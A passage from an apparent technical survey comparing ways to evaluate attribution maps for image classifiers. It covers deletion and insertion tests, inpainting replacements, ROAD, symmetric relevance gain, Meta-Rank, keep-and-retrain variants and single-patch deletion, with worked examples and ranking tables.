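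### The husky in the snow

Picard and colleagues object to inpainting with an example based on a well-known classifier that used background snow to tell huskies from wolves. Suppose a network recognises a husky only by the snow. A faithful map ranks the snow highest, so the deletion test removes some of it. Because snow surrounds the gap, the inpainting model fills it with more snow. The class score hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score. If a map wrongly ranks the dog highest, the inpainting model may replace the dog with snow, which adds to the evidence the network uses.

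They also show that a diffusion model reconstructed almost the same image under two very different masks, one of random pixels and one with a clear structure. Attribution maps that produced these masks would get nearly the same deletion score, and the score would depend on the inpainting model as much as on the network being explained. They conclude that a replacement should not depend on the image being tested, though they expect more reliable inpainting may become possible.

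Defenders of inpainting can reply that the score should not fall here. If the remaining snow makes it nearly certain that the gap contained snow too, the removed pixels gave the network no new information. Covert and colleagues make this argument for conditional replacement, which averages the output over the likely contents of the gap. On this view, the score should fall only when the test has removed so much snow that the rest of the image no longer implies that snow was there.

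Estimating this average takes many fills. Suppose the inpainting model paints snow in nine of ten fills and grass in the tenth, and the network gives "husky" a probability of 0.95 with snow and 0.15 with grass. The average is 0.87, but a test that uses a single fill records either 0.95 or 0.15. Computation grows in proportion to the number of fills, and diffusion models already need a lot of it for each one.

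Blücher and colleagues also found experimental evidence for diffusion. A vision transformer can process an image with some patches left out, so it needs no replacement values. They found that filling the patches with a diffusion model had much the same effect as leaving them out, on both the probability of the original class and the network's internal representation of the remaining patches. This suggests that diffusion doesn't usually add much misleading content. However, they removed patches at random, and averaging over random patches can hide inpainting failures that occur when a map picks out the snow.

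The reply answers the objection for someone who wants to know what information the pixels carry about the class, but not for a developer who suspects that the network relies on the snow and wants a test that gives a better score to the map showing this.

### When both removal orders are wrong

The husky objection also applies to ROAD. Snow is smooth, so a weighted mean of neighbouring pixels restores it almost perfectly without a generative model. MoRF and LeRF can therefore both give the wrong map the better score.

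Suppose a network gives "husky" a score of 0.9, of which the snow contributes 0.6 and the dog 0.3. Map S correctly ranks the snow highest and the dog lowest, while map D does the opposite. The test removes the fifth of the image that each map ranks highest, which is scattered pixels of snow for map S and the whole dog for map D. Interpolation fills the missing pixels of snow with more snow, so the score stays at 0.9. It replaces the dog with a smooth blur, so the score falls to 0.6.

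| Test | Score with map S | Score with map D | Better map according to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF (lower is better) | 0.9 | 0.6 | D |
| LeRF (higher is better) | 0.6 | 0.9 | D |

The MoRF and LeRF tests agree perfectly, but both fail to favor map S, which is the faithful one. They make the same error because they use the same fill, which fails on the same region in both tests. A rise in the MoRF–LeRF correlation from 0.01 to 0.58 therefore shows that the tests have become more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

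Rong and colleagues note that an attribution method might be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels, which would help it more under LeRF than under MoRF. Perfect agreement between the two rankings might therefore not be desirable.

### A replacement made for one network

A grey patch looks empty to a person, but a network may treat it as evidence for some class. Picard and colleagues therefore argue that the replacement should depend on the network, though not on the image. They create it with feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until it produces a chosen response inside the network. Researchers normally use it to find an image that activates a neuron strongly. Here, the aim is an image that activates nothing in the penultimate layer:

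$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|_2^2$$

The formula describes an image as a sum of waves with strengths $r$ and positions $\varphi$. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer. The strengths stay at the dataset average, which gives the image a natural mix of coarse and fine detail, and the optimiser changes only the positions. If all the activations reach zero, the final layer outputs only its biases, which do not depend on the image.

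Picard and colleagues generated such images for nine networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the results differed greatly between networks. They report that the new fill lowers the class scores more efficiently than existing replacements while keeping the images closer to the training data. The fill also avoids the husky problem, because it doesn't take its content from the image being tested.

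However, the formula applies only to an image made entirely of the new fill. In a deletion test, the fill lies next to parts of a real photograph, and the seams between them can activate the network. The optimiser may also stop before it reaches zero, and Picard and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

They show that the fill improves the trade-off, but not that it stabilises the ranking of attribution methods, because they compare rankings only for the eleven existing replacements. A direct test would generate several such fills for the same network from different random starting points and repeat the deletion test with each. If the top-ranked method changed between fills, the choice of replacement would still decide the result, even though every fill met the same criteria.

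## Tests of scores and protocols meant to give one ranking

Some researchers try to stabilise the ranking of attribution methods by changing the score or the protocol instead of the replacement value. They combine the two removal orders, average rankings over many settings, keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, or remove only one patch at a time. A successful change should put the same method first under any reasonable replacement value, and the rankings from two successful changes should agree.

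### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues define the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) as the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve. A higher SRG is better. (One formula in their preprint labels a higher MoRF area as better, but the definition of SRG treats a lower one as better.)

SRG is also the sum of two gains over a random removal order. If $A$ stands for an area and $R$ is the average height of the random curve, then

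$$\mathrm{SRG} = (A_{\text{LeRF}} - R) + (R - A_{\text{MoRF}}) = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}.$$

The gain is at most $R$ under MoRF and at most $1-R$ under LeRF, so both limits change whenever a new replacement value changes $R$. Adding the two gains cancels $R$, so the best possible score is 1 under every replacement value, and a random order always scores 0.

An invented example with two maps shows how this can stabilise a ranking:

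| Replacement | Map | MoRF area | LeRF area | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls fast, $R = 0.2$ | A | 0.10 | **0.60** | **0.50** |
| Score falls fast, $R = 0.2$ | B | **0.08** | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Score falls slowly, $R = 0.7$ | A | **0.30** | 0.80 | **0.50** |
| Score falls slowly, $R = 0.7$ | B | 0.45 | **0.82** | 0.37 |

The winner under MoRF and under LeRF changes with the replacement, but SRG ranks map A first both times. Map A wins because the maps differ by 0.15 in the test with more room and by only 0.02 in the other, so the test with more room determines the SRG ranking. The cancellation of $R$ alone does not explain this result, because $R$ is the same for both maps and subtracting it cannot change their order. The ImageNet rankings of LRP, saliency and integrated gradients fit the same pattern, since the three methods came in that order in both of the tests with more room.

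Across the 40 setups that Blücher and colleagues tested, MoRF gave 17 different rankings, LeRF gave 23 and SRG gave 7. The SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. SRG scores also varied less across setups. For LRP, the standard deviation was about 0.02 with SRG, 0.10 with the MoRF gain alone and 0.11 with the LeRF gain alone. Blücher and colleagues conclude that SRG decouples the test from the replacement value.

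### Where the replacement value still decides

In a linear model, SRG ranks methods the same way MoRF and LeRF do, since those two already agree. In the earlier three-feature example, with sums in place of areas, gradient times input has an SRG of 0.6 and saliency −0.6 when the replacement is zero. With the dark replacement, the scores are −3.4 and 3.4, so the ranking reverses. SRG can correct for scores having little room to differ under one removal order, but the effect of removing a feature, $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, still depends on the replacement value $b_i$.

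An experiment by Blücher and colleagues shows the same dependence in a deep network. They calculated Shapley values for a ResNet-50 with four replacements, then scored each version with SRG under those same replacements. The table shows three of the tests, with each version's distance behind the leader in brackets:

| Replacement in the test | Shapley versions from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Dataset mean | Mean, training patches (0.001), image colour (0.011), inpainting (0.044) |
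| Training patches | Training patches, image colour (0.061), mean (0.065), inpainting (0.072) |
| Classical inpainting | Inpainting, training patches (0.048), image colour (0.062), mean (0.070) |

Each test ranks the version that shares its replacement highest, except the fourth, which used a flat colour from the image and put the version with training patches narrowly ahead of the matching one. The rank correlation between the first and last rows is −0.8, so the ranking of these four versions still depends on the replacement when SRG is used.

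Blücher and colleagues emphasise that this advantage is small compared with the differences between families of methods. In the inpainting test, the worst Shapley version scored 0.40, ahead of LRP at 0.35, saliency at 0.25, integrated gradients at 0.23 and gradient times input at 0.05. Matching added 0.07, more than the 0.05 gap between the worst Shapley version and LRP. When one method leads another by that little, their order may depend on the replacement value.

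Picard and colleagues tested SRG with twelve attribution methods, ten replacement values and 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet. The ranking still changed with the replacement value, and they describe SRG as no more stable than deletion or insertion. Their explanation is that Blücher and colleagues had not tried replacements that strongly remove information.

This explanation can be consistent with the earlier result, in which patches from training photographs made the class probability fall very quickly, because Picard and colleagues measure removal by the combined size of all the raw class scores. A patch from another photograph may raise the score for a different class, so the total need not fall much. The noise and scrambled frequencies they used may also affect the network quite differently from such patches.

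The two experiments differ in other ways. The twelve methods in the wider experiment form 66 pairs that can change places, while the five methods and the random control that Blücher and colleagues ranked form 15. Picard and colleagues define their scores with raw class scores, which have no fixed range, so the argument about limits of $R$ and $1-R$ does not directly apply. They plot the SRG rankings without reporting a rank correlation, so it is hard to compare the amount of movement with that in the seven rankings. Running the original methods with the new replacements would show whether the replacements alone are responsible for the changes in ranking. The wider experiment is good evidence that SRG does not always remove the problem, but weak evidence about the cause.

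### Averaging over datasets and networks

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines many tests because a single one can mislead. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets: satellite images, photographs of dishes, ImageNet photographs and photographs of places. It tests 13 combinations of network and dataset under both MoRF and LeRF, which gives 26 cases.

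They first measured how well the rankings from different cases agree, and called a Spearman correlation strong if it was above 0.8. For three of the networks and three of the datasets, they had every combination:

| What differs between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation did very well under MoRF with a VGG-19 on ImageNet, but came third from last with the same architecture on photographs of dishes. LRP came last under MoRF with an Inception-v4 on ImageNet, but did much better with a ResNet-18 or VGG-19.

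The rankings hardly changed during a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the satellite images and ranked the methods each time. The final ranking differed only slightly from those after 100 and 150 passes. This suggests that the disagreement between cases is not simply noise in the test. But snapshots of one network share most of what it has learned, so the result does not show that networks trained from different random seeds would give the same ranking.

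Duan and colleagues also repeated four of the cases with ROAD and its interpolated fill. All the correlations between the four rankings stayed below 0.8, and they conclude that ROAD is no more consistent than ordinary removal once the networks and datasets vary. This is a harsh test of ROAD, because Rong and colleagues designed it to make the rankings from different removal orders agree on one network, not across networks. An attribution method may be more faithful to one network than to another, and a perfect test would then rank it differently on each. Two of the six comparisons do vary only the removal order, but it is unsurprising that they also stayed below 0.8, since the improved agreement that Rong and colleagues reported for ROAD on CIFAR-10 was only 0.58.

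To combine the 26 rankings, Meta-Rank counts how often each method beats each other method. If method $p$ ranks above method $q$ in a share $P$ of the cases, their final scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Eight methods give 28 such equations, and usually no eight scores satisfy all of them exactly, so the result is a compromise:

| Rank | Attribution method | Score |
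|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| 2 | Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| 3 | DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| 4 | Saliency | −0.05 |
| 5 | LRP | −0.22 |
| 6 | Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| 7 | Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| 8 | Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a coarse class activation map. Deconvolution is an older relative of guided backpropagation.

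The gaps between scores can be converted back into win rates. With natural logarithms, the gap between the first two methods corresponds to a win rate of 56%, or between 14 and 15 of the 26 cases. A fair coin tossed 26 times gives 15 or more heads over a quarter of the time, so first place is not well established. The fourth- to sixth-placed methods are practically tied. By contrast, Deconvolution's score implies that it loses to the seventh-placed method about 95% of the time.

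The scores add up to zero, so a negative score only means that a method did worse than the average of this group. Adding another very poor method would raise the scores of all the others. The benchmark also has no control map, so even the top-ranked method might not do better than an edge filter.

### What an average rank hides

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across settings so that researchers cannot manipulate results by reporting only the most favourable setting. In their MNIST scores, the order with noise was saliency, Kernel SHAP, LRP; with blur, it was LRP, saliency, Kernel SHAP. Saliency therefore has the best average rank at 1.5, followed by LRP at 2 and Kernel SHAP at 2.5, although LRP ranked first with blur.

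If the list contained two more smooth replacements that gave the same order as blur, LRP would win with an average rank of 1.5, against 1.75 for saliency. A researcher who wants LRP to win can therefore add smooth replacements to the list instead of picking one favorable test. Choosing the list before anyone sees the results would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide how many kinds of noise and blur to include.

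The mix of cases affects the final ranking in Meta-Rank too. Satellite images make up 10 of the 26 cases and photographs of places make up 4, so satellite images get more than twice the weight. Because the ranking differs so much between cases, an average over them is of little use to a doctor choosing a method for X-rays or an engineer with one particular network.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the tests share. Duan and colleagues expect the bias from replaced pixels to be more neutral over a more diverse set of cases. This would be true if the bias favoured different methods in different cases. But if removing single pixels always favours maps with scattered high scores, adding datasets will make the wrong ranking look more certain. Meta-Rank varies the network, the dataset and the removal order but not the replacement value, so its average doesn't protect against a poor choice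 of replacement.

### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Cai and colleagues propose a different fix for retraining tests. A map scores well on ROAR only if it identifies all the pixels that are useful for the task, including any that the original network did not use. ROAR also leaves the misleading negative pixels in the image. Cai and colleagues therefore propose keep and retrain (KEAR), which keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and trains a new network. KEAR is LeRF with retraining, so it replaces the negative pixels first, and higher accuracy is better.

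Keep and fine-tune (KAFT) needs less computation than KEAR because it starts from the network being explained instead of training from scratch, and it uses only a fifth of the training images. A faster version, KAFT-C, freezes every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the images and a tenth of the usual passes through them, KAFT-C is 100 times as fast as KEAR. Freezing the earlier layers also keeps the tested network closer to the one that the maps explain.

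A companion test removes pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores and again retrains only the last layer. The combined score is the area between the two accuracy curves, as the share of replaced pixels rises from 10% to 90%. This resembles SRG with retraining, except that the companion test ignores the sign of the attribution scores. Higher is better:

| Data and network | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
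|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | **72.5** |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | **20.0** |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | **21.7** |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | **21.5** |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | **14.4** | 3.3 |

With 90% of the pixels replaced, the ROAR ranking of these methods differed across the three smaller datasets. Integrated gradients ranked first on all three under KEAR, KAFT and KAFT-C.

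On the Swin transformer, integrated gradients barely beat a random order. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The class score may be nearly flat along most of the path from the reference input, so the method averages gradients that carry little information. Effects of different pixels may also cancel along a straight path. For example, when the function $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$ is explained at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), both features get a score of zero because they stay equal along the path, although changing either one alone would change the output. A version that adds noise to the points on the path scored 30.1 on both ImageNet networks, the best result on each. This is consistent with either explanation.

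The case for these tests rests partly on the assumption that integrated gradients should beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad should beat saliency. Cai and colleagues treat results that match this expectation as evidence that the tests work. The expectation also depends on the replacement value. They use the reference input of integrated gradients to define an absent pixel, which gives that method an advantage in a linear model. They defend this choice by arguing that a map only has meaning relative to its reference input, and that a different replacement would bias the evaluation. This defence is reasonable for integrated gradients, but saliency and SmoothGrad have no reference input to match.

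Matching cannot be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients failed on the Swin transformer. Another reason is that expected gradients, which averages over many reference inputs drawn from the data, scored 20.7 on the ResNet-50, almost as high as integrated gradients. Running KAFT-C with a second replacement value would show how much matching contributes.

Mask leakage is also a problem, and here it improves a map's score, as it does under LeRF. Freezing most of the network should limit what the network can learn about mask outlines, though the frozen layers may already respond to shapes. Training the last layer on the masks alone would measure how much leakage remains.

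Retraining also does not prevent an attribution method from being optimised for the test. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang's *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (2024), which treats the result of a deletion test on a fixed network as an objective to optimise. The removal order that changes the prediction most does not necessarily describe how the model works. A similar problem can arise when the second network is trained too, as with the selectors that learn to encode a class in the mask.

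### Removing one patch at a time

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) presents the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), which avoids both unfamiliar inputs and leakage. The experimenter trains the network on images with one patch removed at a position that does not depend on the image. At test time, the experimenter removes one patch at a time and records how much the output drops. The score is the correlation between these drops and the map's attributions for the same patches.

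The network was trained on images with missing patches, so a test image with one patch removed resembles its training data. The positions of the missing patches in training are independent of the image and therefore of its class, so the mask information $I(C;M)$ in the earlier decomposition is zero. If the classes are "left" and "right", for example, a hole lies on the left equally often for both, so its position doesn't help predict the class.

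In ROAR, the attribution map determines which parts of each image are removed. IDSDS tests every attribution method on the same altered images and uses the map only to calculate the correlation, so a method can't gain or lose from the shape of its own mask. IDSDS can also compare all the methods using one trained network, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each method.

However, IDSDS never removes two patches together. In the earlier bird example, it would record a fall of 1 for removing a single wing and 3 for removing the beak, but miss the fall of 6 for removing both wings. It therefore favours a map that rates the beak three times as high as a wing, and gives a worse score to one that gives the wings more credit for their joint effect. The tested network was also specially trained, so the result may not apply to an ordinary one.

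The design also doesn't remove the influence of the replacement value. Suppose that, after training, the network is the linear model from the worked example. With a zero replacement, the falls for the three features are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which have a rank correlation of 1 with gradient times input and −1 with saliency. With a dark replacement, the falls are 1.9, 2.8 and 3.6, and the correlations are −1 with gradient times input and 1 with saliency. The training data includes the replacement value, but the score still measures a comparison with that particular value. Occlusion with the same patches and the same value would get a perfect correlation, because its scores are the measured falls.

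*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* ranks 23 attribution methods by this score. Integrated gradients can score higher than class activation maps and methods that perturb the input, and networks designed to be explainable score far higher than standard ones. The score also allows comparisons between networks, so the paper could test network design choices. Some choices consistently improved the score for many attribution methods, but there was a trade-off between the score and the network's accuracy.

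### The repaired rankings side by side

SRG, Meta-Rank and the combined score from KAFT-C and its companion test have several attribution methods in common. Higher is better in every column, though the units differ:

| Attribution method | SRG, ResNet-50 | Meta-Rank, 26 cases | Keep and fine-tune, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **0.35** | −0.22 | not tested |
| Saliency | 0.25 | −0.05 | 2.8 |
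| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 2.07 | **21.5** |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | **2.32** | 13.0 |

SRG and Meta-Rank put the four methods in opposite orders. Keep and fine-tune tests three of the four and, like Meta-Rank, ranks saliency last among them, but it puts integrated gradients clearly ahead of gradient times input. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, such as the 0.02 between saliency and integrated gradients under SRG. But the gap between LRP and gradient times input is large under both SRG and Meta-Rank, with opposite signs.

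Patch size probably explains part of the conflict. The SRG scores in the table come from images divided into 25 large patches, and Blücher and colleagues averaged the attribution scores within each patch. Gradient times input has many positive and negative scores, which can cancel when averaged. Taking absolute values before averaging raised its SRG from 0.05 to 0.19. Meta-Rank sorts individual pixels, so no scores cancel. Patch size is unlikely to be the only cause, since Blücher and colleagues report that saliency also beats integrated gradients with 5,000 small patches.

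The scores also differ in whether they change the network and in what they measure. Keep and fine-tune trains the network's last layer on the altered images, while Meta-Rank and SRG leave the network unchanged. SRG measures the probability of the original class, and the other two measure accuracy. Applying all three scores to the same ResNet-50, with the same maps, patches and replacement value, would show which of these differences reverses the order.
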